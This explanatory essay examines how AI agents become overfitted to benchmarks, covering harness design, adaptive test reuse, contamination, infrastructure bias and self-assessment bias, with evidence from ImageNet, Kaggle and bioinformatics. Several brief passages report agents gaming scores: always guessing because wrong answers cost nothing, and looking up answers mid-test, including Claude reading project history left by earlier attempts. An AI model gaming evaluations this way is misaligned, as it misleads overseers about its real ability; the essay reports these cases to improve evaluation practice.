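# Building AI agents and their evaluation metrics together: overfitting, shared infrastructure and independent validation

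## How an agent's design and its score become linked

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, such as searching files, running commands, reading the results and trying again. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. The scores influence decisions about which models to deploy and how to design agents. A team often knows the scoring rule in advance and may adjust its agent, by hand or with software, until the score goes up. A high score can then come from ability or from a close fit between the agent and that test, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

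An agent's design and its score can become linked without anyone acting in bad faith. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recommends that teams write tests ("evals", short for evaluations) for things their agent cannot yet do and then revise the agent until it does them well. This is ordinary engineering, but a problem arises when someone later takes the score as evidence of how the agent will do on work it wasn't tuned for.

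### One coding task, from the instruction to the verdict

Anthropic gives the example of a web application that lets people log in with an empty password field. A user reports the problem in a few sentences, and an agent has to fix it.

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write that an agent equals a language model plus a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness, which many writers call the scaffold, is everything else: the prompts, tools, memory and code that controls the order of events. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also includes settings in the harness, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

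For the login fault, the harness puts the user's report into a prompt with general instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to search the code for "password". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey of such systems by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), divides the work into understanding the report, gathering the relevant code and documents, finding the faulty lines, writing a patch (a file that lists the changes to make) and checking candidate patches before submitting one. Some harnesses fix this order in advance, while others let the model choose its next step. This affects what a score means, because whoever wrote a fixed-order harness has already done part of the problem-solving.

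The grader is the tests, code or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 coding tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They looked for repairs that human developers had already made and that came with new tests. They ran those tests on the code before and after each repair, and kept a task only if at least one test went from fail to pass. An agent receives the user's report and the code as it stood before the repair, then submits a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that used to fail, along with older ones (a median of 51 per task) that check whether the rest of the software still works. A task is solved only if the patch passes all of these tests, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

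In the login case, one test would send an empty password and check that it is refused, and another would check that the correct password still opens the account. These tests check only those two cases, so a patch that refuses an empty password but accepts a single blank space would pass unless someone wrote a test for that too. For qualities that tests cannot measure, such as how good a written answer is, developers use another language model with a marking scheme, or human reviewers.

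Evaluations run on test infrastructure, which is the software and machines that carry them out, including the environment the agent works in, the resource limits, the graders and the logs. For coding tasks, the environment is typically a container, a sealed-off workspace with the project already installed. If the agent's commands use more memory than the limit allows, the system can shut the container down, and the attempt may fail before the agent has written any of the solution. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* therefore describes these evaluations as "end-to-end system tests", in which any component may affect the result. Engineers often call the software that runs the test an "evaluation harness", which is different from the agent harness, although the same company may write both.

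### What each set of tasks may be used for

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write down the aim of harness design formally. For a fixed model, the designer wants the harness *H* with the highest expected score over the whole range of tasks that the agent will face:

*H*\* = arg max over *H* of E[ *r*(*τ*, *x*) ]

Here *x* is a task from that range, *τ* is the record of the agent's attempt at it, *r* is the grader's score and E is the average over tasks and attempts. Nobody can compute this average because the range includes every software fault that a user might ever report, so developers compute the average over the few dozen or few hundred tasks they have. The two averages can diverge as the design proceeds, and the standard precaution is to divide the tasks into sets with different permissions.

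Developers may use results on the search set however they like to improve the agent, including by reading failed attempts, working out what went wrong and rewriting the harness. The validation set serves only for choosing among candidate agents. A developer may compare total scores on it but should not read the failures and write fixes for them. The held-out test set plays no part in designing or choosing the agent. Ideally, the developer runs it once, at the end, on the agent already chosen. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, into 45 for search, 10 for validation and 34 held out. This split leaves so few tasks for the final test that each one is worth almost three percentage points.

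A validation score cannot also serve as the final score, because each choice a developer bases on it adds some luck to the result. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the Act's definitions, describes validation data as used partly to tune whatever training does not set, which would seem to include prompts and control code. Testing data are used for "an independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market.

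Public benchmarks make the separation hard to keep. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that statistical theory called for test sets to be locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use. A team that works against a public benchmark for months and then reports its score on the same tasks has used one set for all three purposes. Such repeated testing on the same tasks, with each result shaping the next version, is called adaptive reuse. Held-out tests range from new tasks of a familiar type to tasks that the developer never sees, and they do not all give the same protection.

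### Three routes from the metric to the design

A designer who knows the scoring rule can shape an agent around it before running any tasks. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct patch and nothing for a wrong patch or no patch. The designer instructs the agent to always submit something and never stop to ask for clarification. A few guesses are correct, so the score rises. In real use, the same agent gives users confident patches for bug reports that were too vague to act on. Knowing the rule can also improve the design. A designer who knows that the older tests must still pass will have the agent run the project's full test suite before it submits, which an employer would also want.

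A team can raise an agent's score without any insight into the rule, by trying many versions and keeping the best. Suppose that a team writes forty wordings of a prompt and runs each once on the same 50 tasks, and that the wording makes no difference, so every attempt has a 60% chance of success. A typical version solves about 30 tasks, but the best of the forty will probably solve 36 or more by luck. If it solves 36, the team reports 72%, but the same version will solve only about 60% of new tasks. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, points to a cartoon that illustrates the same problem with jelly beans. If enough colours are tested for a link with acne, one will eventually appear to have it. When the versions do differ in ability, the winner will usually be one of the better ones, but its score will still tend to overstate its ability, by an amount that depends on the number of versions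 and tasks. Engineers have long done this kind of search by hand, as Lee and colleagues note, and software can now do it for them.

An agent's design and its score can also become linked when the agent and the test share software or authors. Suppose an engineer writes a task that asks for a backup script but doesn't say where to save it, and a grader that looks for the script in a folder called "tools". The same engineer wrote the agent's prompt, which tells the agent to save every script in "tools", as the team usually does. That agent passes, while a rival that writes an equally good script but saves it elsewhere fails. Nobody tuned the agent to the test, and the engineer may never have looked at a score. Anthropic describes the same fault in some Terminal-Bench tasks, where the tests assumed a file path that the instruction did not give.

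### Overfitting, contamination and infrastructure bias

These routes can produce errors that look alike on a leaderboard but need different remedies. Overfitting is improvement on the tasks or metric used in development that does not carry over to new cases of the same kind. If a new prompt raises the score by ten points on the development tasks but by three on new tasks of the same kind, seven of the ten points are overfitting.

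Contamination is the exposure of a model to test tasks or answers during training. Its effects are stored in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and the people who design the harness may have had nothing to do with it. The SWE-bench tasks come from public projects whose human-written fixes are also public, so a model trained on a copy that includes the fix could have seen the answer. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed better for the exam.

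Infrastructure bias is the part of a score caused by the test infrastructure, or by software the agent shares with it, rather than by the agent's ability. This is a working term, not an established one. Anthropic writes of "infrastructure noise" and "confounders", while Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, treat related problems as a "measurement confound". They write a score as *S*(*m*, *c*, *j*), where *m* is the model, *c* the scaffold and *j* the scorer, and point out that on a leaderboard *c* and *j* are fixed and the result is then treated as a property of *m* alone. Memory and time limits could be a further term. "Bias" seems a better word than "noise" for much of this, because noise shrinks when one averages over many runs, whereas a file path or memory limit that suits one agent will favour it on every run. The bias can raise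 or lower a score, as in the example, where the unstated folder helps the house agent and hurts the rival.

One way to distinguish overfitting, contamination and infrastructure bias is by which change removes the false part of the score. Fresh tasks remove the gain from overfitting to the old ones. They also remove the gain from contamination if they were written after the model was trained and do not copy old material. Running the untuned harness on the old tasks separates these two, because it removes the gain from overfitting but leaves the advantage of a contaminated model. Neither change necessarily removes infrastructure bias, because the tasks may still run on the same machines under the same unstated conventions. Only a different test set-up would show how much those contributed.

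The boundaries between these problems are not always clear. An agent that always guesses because wrong answers carry no penalty will keep its gain on new tasks if the same rule scores them. It has overfitted to the metric, and only a different way of judging its work would reveal that. An agent may also find answers during the test itself. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists this as "benchmark lookup", which differs from contamination because the agent is exposed to the answers after training. When the answers are in files left over from earlier attempts, the infrastructure is at fault. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the project history left by previous attempts.

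### Three views and four questions

People who agree that all these errors occur disagree about how large they are. Some think building against a known metric does little harm, because a clear target mostly produces real improvement and ordinary precautions catch the rest. Others think developers' own scores run high, because the people who tune and select an agent also report its results, often on the same tasks they used to build it. A third group thinks the main distortion comes from shared test infrastructure, because a score then measures the combination of model, harness and test software and is weaker evidence about any one of them than it appears.

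These views differ on four questions. How much of an optimised agent's gain carries over to new tasks? Do held-out tests stay independent once developers start learning from the results? What do outsiders find when they try to reproduce a result (independent replication) or deliberately look for ways a good score could be undeserved (adversarial validation)? And are those outsiders independent enough if they depend on the developer for access, software or money?

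## The view that building against known metrics does little harm

Defenders of this view often start with the problems of a team without fixed tests. Anthropic describes developers who get surprisingly far on manual checks and intuition, until users complain that the agent feels worse after an update. The developers can then only guess at a cause and try things out. They cannot tell a real decline from ordinary variation, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. They also cannot check before release whether fixing one fault has caused another.

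Anthropic's alternative is "eval-driven development", in which the team writes tests for an ability before the agent has it. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Even a small set of tasks can reveal effects that large. If an agent has a 60% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, its total score typically varies by about seven percentage points from run to run by chance, so a 25-point gain will stand out but a three-point gain will not. Once the agent passes a task reliably, the team can keep that task as a regression test to detect any later loss of the ability.

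Writing the tests also forces people to agree on what they want. Two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in an unusual case, and writing a pass-or-fail rule for that case makes them choose one. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first relied on feedback from employees and users. It later added tests for narrow behaviours such as concision and file edits, and then for harder ones such as over-engineering, where an agent builds more than the job needs.

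On this view, developers are supposed to know the metric, and the danger is a metric that covers only half of what they want. Anthropic points out that if a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the team may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's own team added questions that the model should answer from memory, then kept tuning against the larger set. Lambert (2026) makes a similar point about hill-climbing, which means raising a score step by step, in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*: "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

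Anthropic's staff distrust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts, and the company warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they don't match real use. It recommends combining them with monitoring of the live product, trials on real users and human review. Anthropic supports the overall approach with examples from its own teams and customers. It offers no controlled comparison of teams that did and did not work this way, so defenders have to turn to an older field for measurements.

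### Scores that change and rankings that hold

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the scientific case for this view in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Hardt accepts many criticisms of benchmarks, including that they invite gaming and that their results often fail to transfer to the real world. But machine learning advanced mainly through competition on benchmarks, so anyone who thinks the progress was real has to explain why they worked. In an essay for the institute, Hardt argues that the ranking of models largely carries over from one dataset to another, although accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. A researcher choosing which of two designs to build on needs only the ranking.

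Most of the evidence comes from image classification, in which a model names what a picture shows. ImageNet, the central benchmark of the 2010s, has 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 has ten categories of tiny pictures, and more than 15,000 papers report results on it. Researchers competed on the same test pictures for years, which is adaptive reuse on a very large scale.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this harm by building new versions of both test sets. For ImageNet, they returned to the original source, Flickr, took pictures uploaded in a similar period and paid online workers to select them under nearly the original instructions. They collected 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, then ran existing models on them. Every model did worse on the new pictures, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage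 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

A fall like this can have several causes, which Recht and colleagues separate in an equation. Let *L* be a model's error rate, *S* the old test set and *D* the full range of pictures it came from, with *S′* and *D′* for the new ones:

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S′*) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D′*)] + [*L*(*D′*) − *L*(*S′*)]

The first bracketed term is overfitting through reuse, the second is any difference in difficulty between the old and new kinds of picture, and the third is chance variation in which pictures were sampled. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most, so nearly all of the fall on ImageNet must have come from overfitting or a difference in difficulty.

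One model's results could not show which was the cause, so Recht and colleagues compared models from about a decade of research. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test, so they should have lost the most accuracy if reuse were to blame, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. The accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2, and the order of all the models hardly changed.

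Accuracy may have fallen because the new pictures were harder. From the same pool of candidate pictures, Recht and colleagues built three test sets that differed in how many workers had agreed that a picture showed its category. All three had correct labels. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was about 12 points lower on the set with the least agreement, 3 points lower on the middle set and 2 points higher on the set with the most. A detail of how people selected the pictures could therefore explain the entire fall.

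The growing lead is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a harder test spreads out models that were close to the maximum. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a classifier has skill *s* and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, to the accuracies removes the spreading. On CIFAR-10, an older method's accuracy fell by 12.5 points and the best model's by only 2.9, but on the converted scale both fell by about 0.45, as they would if the pictures were uniformly harder. On ImageNet, the converted fall is about 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best model, so the later model may be slightly more overfitted. The experiment is good evidence against large overfitting that grows with tuning, but, as Recht and colleagues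 acknowledge, it cannot exclude overfitting that affects every model about equally.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner test because its format removes the difference in difficulty. Kaggle usually splits the test examples at random into a public and a private part. Entrants receive all the examples, but not the answers or which part each example belongs to. They submit predictions for every example but see only their public score until the competition closes, when the private score decides the winner. The private part therefore works as a fresh sample from the same source. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

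If entrants had overfitted badly, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two rose together in all but one, and the organisers of that one confirmed a problem with how they had divided the data. The most popular competition received 35,247 submissions and showed no large gap between public and private scores. Among the top tenth of entries, where overfitting should be worst, its effects were typically below one percentage point.

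Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of overfitting. In most of the largest competitions, big gaps were more common than chance would predict. The excess was greatest among the top entries and smallest among teams' first entries, which were made before any feedback. Adaptive reuse would cause this pattern, but the calculation assumes that entries are unrelated, and many probably came from the same software libraries. Five competitions had much larger average gaps. One had the faulty division, and the other four had very little test data, in one case recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

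Neither study shows that a ranking would hold on very different material. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt) recreated ImageNet by searching web captions, and models trained on the original did significantly worse on the copy. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) describes a dataset built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, except in size. It has 1,000 unrelated categories that ImageNet lacks, with 1,000 web pictures in each. The pictures were chosen by matching captions to dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels, so many were wrong.

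They then took nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new data. They already knew the ImageNet order and might have adjusted a model until it ranked where they expected, so they fixed the tuning options in advance and gave every design the same budget. The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but on both datasets the best design scored about one and a half times as high as AlexNet.

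This is strong evidence that a decade of work on ImageNet did more than fit models to ImageNet. It is less informative about comparisons between models of similar ability. The nine designs were milestones that span a wide range of ability, and when Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped. An earlier study they discuss found that rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt also caution against extending their result to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do.

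### Why heavy reuse did so little damage

In theory, repeated testing can do far more harm in the worst case than these studies found. The size of the tests explains part of the difference. In the earlier example of forty equally good prompts, the top-scoring one scores about 15 points above its true rate on average with 50 tasks, but only about one point above it with 10,000. The large image benchmarks and most of the popular Kaggle competitions were in this safer range.

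Recht and colleagues propose two further reasons, though their data give little reason to prefer either. One is that researchers may learn little from a test. An earlier paper by Blum and Hardt described a leaderboard called the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Entrants therefore learn nothing from small, lucky changes and cannot build on them. Researchers may follow a similar rule without intending to, because they mostly adopt designs that clearly beat the best result so far. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's phrase for this norm, the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new method is justified largely by outperforming the state of the art.

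They also propose that the models were too alike to overfit in many different ways. Researchers trained similar networks on the same pictures with similar methods, and on CIFAR-10 the networks made many of the same errors. Suppose two models each get 80% of 10,000 pictures right. If their errors are unrelated, luck alone will typically separate their scores by about 0.6 points. If one is right and the other wrong on only 500 pictures, the figure drops to about 0.2, so picking the higher scorer gains less from luck.

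Roelofs and colleagues also observe that, in these competitions, it was easier to make real progress than to overfit substantially. An entrant who saw only a total score had no efficient way to find out which test examples to cheat on, whereas a better method raised both the public and private scores.

Given this record, frequently replacing tests seems less necessary, and it has problems of its own. Some researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks, in which people keep adding new examples that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. With a fixed test that everyone knows, researchers can at least compare results from different years.

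### How far the record applies to agents

Each of these protections is weaker for AI agents. First, the benchmarks are much smaller. Both SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench have far fewer than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. That figure comes from classification contests and may not apply exactly to agents, but in both cases chance affects scores more when the benchmark is smaller.

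The people or programs tuning an agent also see much more than a Kaggle entrant, who received one number per submission. On 100 tasks, such a number can take only 101 values, so it reveals little about any single task. Software that searches for better agent harnesses, such as the Meta-Harness system of Lee and colleagues, reads the full record of failed attempts along with the test results. That record may include the name of the failed test, the value it expected and the file it looked for. This feedback is close to complete, while the Ladder explanation depends on feedback being limited.

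Most image researchers could also see some of the answers, since they developed their models on ImageNet pictures whose labels were public. But they mainly adjusted network designs and training settings, and it is hard to encode the answer to one particular picture in the number of layers. An agent's prompt can hold an instruction as specific as the one about the "tools" folder, which may fix one task and do nothing for others. The control code can contain any rule a programmer could write. The range of possible harnesses is therefore much wider than the range of image networks researchers tried, and two harnesses with equal scores may have little in common.

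The reassuring results come from conditions that differ from those of agent development. This difference doesn't prove that tuned agents overfit badly, and only experiments on tuned harnesses can settle how much it matters.

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that defenders and critics of benchmarks talk past each other because they have different uses of the same score in mind. A benchmark can guide researchers towards better systems without certifying that any of them is ready for use. Hardt's evidence supports using benchmarks as a guide. But a hospital or bank that wants to know whether an agent fails on one task in ten or one in three needs the absolute score, and according to Hardt, that score doesn't carry over even between similar datasets.

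### What Hardt considers broken, and the repair

Hardt does not claim that the record of the ImageNet years is still reassuring today. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, introduces Hardt as believing that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". The essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems details faults in the rankings themselves, the part of benchmarking that used to work.

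One fault comes from combining many tasks into a single ranking, as developers now do because a language model can attempt almost anything. Hardt compares this to an election, where no method of combining votes is perfect. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's position over three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, and model B does the reverse, so A leads. Two weak models then join. They finish last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, which pushes A down to fourth place. A's average position is now 2 and B's is 1.67, so B leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that rankings over more varied tasks are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

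Another fault is that language models used as graders favour their own answers. Using them becomes tempting once the systems under test outperform human evaluators. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small number of human judgements, but when the system under test is at least as good as its judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would. Agent benchmarks that grade by running code avoid much of this problem, but it remains in those that use a model to assess written work.

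Hardt addresses the problem that nobody outside a company knows what data its model was trained on. In the ImageNet years, everyone trained on the same pictures, so a higher score pointed to a better design. Language models learn from huge and differing collections of web text, and one may score higher simply because its collection held more material that resembles the test. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model (training it a little further) on the same task-specific data before the test. Any remaining difference in their scores is then better evidence of a difference in ability.

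The remedy is consistent with the central idea of this view, since it lets everyone prepare for a known test as long as they prepare equally. An evaluator could extend it to agents by giving each team the same search set, number of trial runs and access to failed attempts, then comparing the finished agents on a held-out test set. Salaudeen and Hardt imposed a similar rule when they gave all nine designs an equal tuning budget. Public agent leaderboards would need to control, or at least record, how much tuning went into each entry. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model that its developer may not give.

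## The view that developers' own scores run high

People who think developers' own scores run high point out that readers usually cannot tell whether a developer tried three versions of an agent or three hundred. The number matters because luck inflates the best of many scores even when everyone is honest, as in the example of the forty prompts.

### What choosing the best of fifty does to a score

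Suppose a team tests 50 versions of an agent on 100 tasks, and every version would succeed on 60% of tasks of this kind. The standard error of each score, which measures how far it typically strays from 60% by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The best score therefore averages about 60 + 2.25 × 4.9, or 71%. If the team then runs the winning version on fresh tasks, its score will average 60% again.

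Real versions of an agent usually share a model and much of the harness, so luck inflates the best score less, as with the image classifiers that made many of the same errors. If the versions' scores correlate at 0.5, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5) and the best score averages about 68%, which is still eight points too high.

Versions usually differ in ability too, in which case part of the gain is real. Suppose the true success rates of the 50 versions are spread around 60% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the same as the noise, and that the noise is independent. The best score then averages about 76%, and the version that earned it has a true rate of about 68%. That version is about eight points better than the average version, but its score is also about eight points too high.

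These figures are averages, and a cautious buyer may want to know how wrong a score could be. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, if a team tests one version on *n* randomly drawn tasks, the chance that the score misses the true rate by more than *t* is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). With *k* versions, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this total equal to an acceptable failure probability *d* and solving for *t* gives

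*t* = √( ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*n*) )

For 50 versions on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with *d* = 0.05, *t* is about 0.21, so the team can be 95% sure that all 50 scores lie within 21 points of the truth. The margin would be about 14 points for a single version and 26 for 5,000. It grows slowly with extra versions because *k* appears only inside a logarithm. The number of tasks has a much larger effect. To get the margin for 50 versions down to five points, the team would need about 1,500 tasks.

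The 21-point bound is conservative, since picking the best of 50 equally good and independent versions would typically inflate the score on 89 tasks by about 12 points. But the bound assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will face, and nobody chooses benchmark tasks that way.

### When each result shapes the next version

The formula holds only if the team fixed all 50 versions before it saw any results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that it is easy to correct for testing a fixed list, but that the correction fails once earlier results influence what the team tries next. This practice is called adaptive reuse, and agent developers mostly work this way. Hardt explains that once a team changes its model because of a score, the model depends on the test data, and the usual reason for trusting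 the test no longer applies.

A counting argument from Dwork and colleagues' paper shows how much this can matter. Suppose the developer learns from each test only whether the new version beat the previous one. After 50 tests there are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of answers, about a quadrillion, and each might have led the developer to build a different final agent. A guarantee has to cover all of those agents, because the developer's choice among them depended on results from the same tasks. Replacing *k* with 2⁵⁰ in the formula gives a margin of about 46 points on 89 tasks, which is nearly useless. Because the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to *k*, the margin now grows as √(*k*/*n*) instead of √(ln *k*/*n*).

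Simple procedures can inflate a test score, so the problem is not just a weak guarantee. Suppose someone flips coins to fill in 50 answer sheets for a test of 100 yes-or-no questions and learns only each sheet's total score. The best sheet will score about 61% on average. If they then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and let all 50 sheets vote on each question, the vote will get about 71% right on average, or about 96% with 500 sheets. On new questions the same method would do no better than a coin. Only the final vote, with its reversed answers, depends on earlier results, since all the sheets could have been filled in beforehand. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example in which an analyst builds an impressive-looking model out of pure noise.

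It is less clear how often this happens by accident. In their 2014 paper, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting, but Roelofs and colleagues later found that its effects there were usually small. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, offer one explanation. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one if there are only two options, but rules out very little if there are 1,000, as in ImageNet. Their best deliberate attack on a test set of 50,000 ImageNet pictures began with a good model, used 5,000 submissions and overfitted by only about 3%. They think it unlikely that a well-intentioned researcher would do this by accident.

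A coding task has far more than 1,000 possible wrong answers, so a developer who saw only total scores would probably be fairly safe from this kind of overfitting. But agent developers can usually read the failed attempts too. The √(*k*/*n*) result assumes that the developer sees only accuracy figures, so it does not describe the worst case for one who also reads the failures.

### Authors who test their own methods

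Neither the averages nor the bounds measure how much real developers overstate their scores. Some direct evidence comes from bioinformatics, where researchers write software to process biological data. The paper that introduces a new method normally compares it with older ones.

Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self‐assessment trap*, surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods. The researchers' own method came out best in "an unreasonable majority of cases", and none of the papers reported a method that was good but not the best. Norel and colleagues put much of the blame on journals, whose referees and editors require authors to compare their own work with its rivals and so make them "judge, jury and executioner". Most papers that reported the best performance used only one or two performance measures. When a paper used more than two, most methods did not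 come first on all of them.

The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) recalls a genomics meeting where every speaker showed a table ranking their own method first and a program called Bowtie second. The writer concluded that Bowtie was the best. This conclusion has some merit, because none of the speakers had a reason to favour Bowtie.

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) tested the same idea quantitatively in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*. They studied methods for cleaning up the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that had been compared at least twice, first in the paper that introduced the newer one and again in a later paper by researchers who had developed neither. The later paper could be a dedicated comparison study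 or one that introduced a third method. Because they followed the same pairs across both kinds of paper, they could not mistake the general improvement of methods over time for bias.

In the introducing papers, the newer method beat the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. In later, neutral papers, it won 64.3% of 77 comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. Many papers contained several tests, and when Buchka and colleagues counted each test separately, the newer method won 83.2% of 164 tests in introducing papers and 61.2% of 667 in neutral ones. The gap is smaller on this count partly because authors report losses on some tests even when they rank their method first overall.

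Buchka and colleagues describe their study as illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were which. They recorded which method performed better but not by how much. They could not calculate confidence intervals because many of the comparisons came from the same papers or involved the same methods. Even with these limitations, the gaps of 30 and 22 points are large.

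The gap can arise even when no one bends their results. If authors publish a method only when it wins, some published methods will have won by luck, and their scores will fall in later tests, just as the score of the best of 50 equal agents falls in a fresh test. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, illustrate this with ten teams that all have the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One sees an improvement by chance, another tunes the method until it looks better, and readers hear only from those two. Boulesteix and her colleagues also surveyed 55 papers on classification methods. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none of the 43 reported that it did worse than existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of them found no clear winner.

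Boulesteix and colleagues describe three sources of over-optimism within a single team. Researchers may search for data sets on which their method happens to do well. They may choose a setting that favours it, such as a particular way of filtering the data beforehand. And they may keep adjusting the method to the data sets they use during development. Boulesteix and colleagues consider this last problem the most subtle, because trial and error is also how most ideas become good enough to use. Agent developers face equivalent choices when they decide which benchmarks to report, how much time and how many attempts to allow, and how long to keep tuning the harness against the same tasks.

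Unequal debugging effort adds to this. Researchers look hard for a programming error when their own method gives a strange result, but tend to accept a strange result from a rival method. A developer whose own agent crashes halfway through a task will probably fix the crash and run the task again, but may simply record a failure if a competitor's agent crashes. The developer need not intend to bias the comparison, since each decision looks reasonable on its own.

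For a comparison to count as neutral, Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions:

- The comparison is the main purpose of the work, so the work does not exist to introduce a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral towards the methods they compare.
- They choose the methods, data sets and measures of success in a rational way.

In a later paper, *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (2017), Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier take the condition on authors to mean that authors should have no favourite method and, at least as a group, should have about equal experience with every method. They admit this is very hard to achieve. One of their suggestions is to borrow blinding from medical trials. The people who decide whether a bad result deserves investigation would see the methods only as A, B and C, so they couldn't look harder for errors in their favourite.

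An announcement of a new agent cannot be neutral in this sense, because its purpose is to introduce the agent. Boulesteix and colleagues would still treat its figures as an illustration that the method is promising, but would leave the comparison to other people.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known attempt to show the same problem in AI concerns language models in conversation, not agents. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. Under the usual scaling, a model with score *A* beats one with score *B* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

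In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources of data on about two million of these contests. They found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and that the leaderboard did not require them to publish every result. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. They found none from academic laboratories. A company can therefore release the version that scores best and leave the other scores unpublished.

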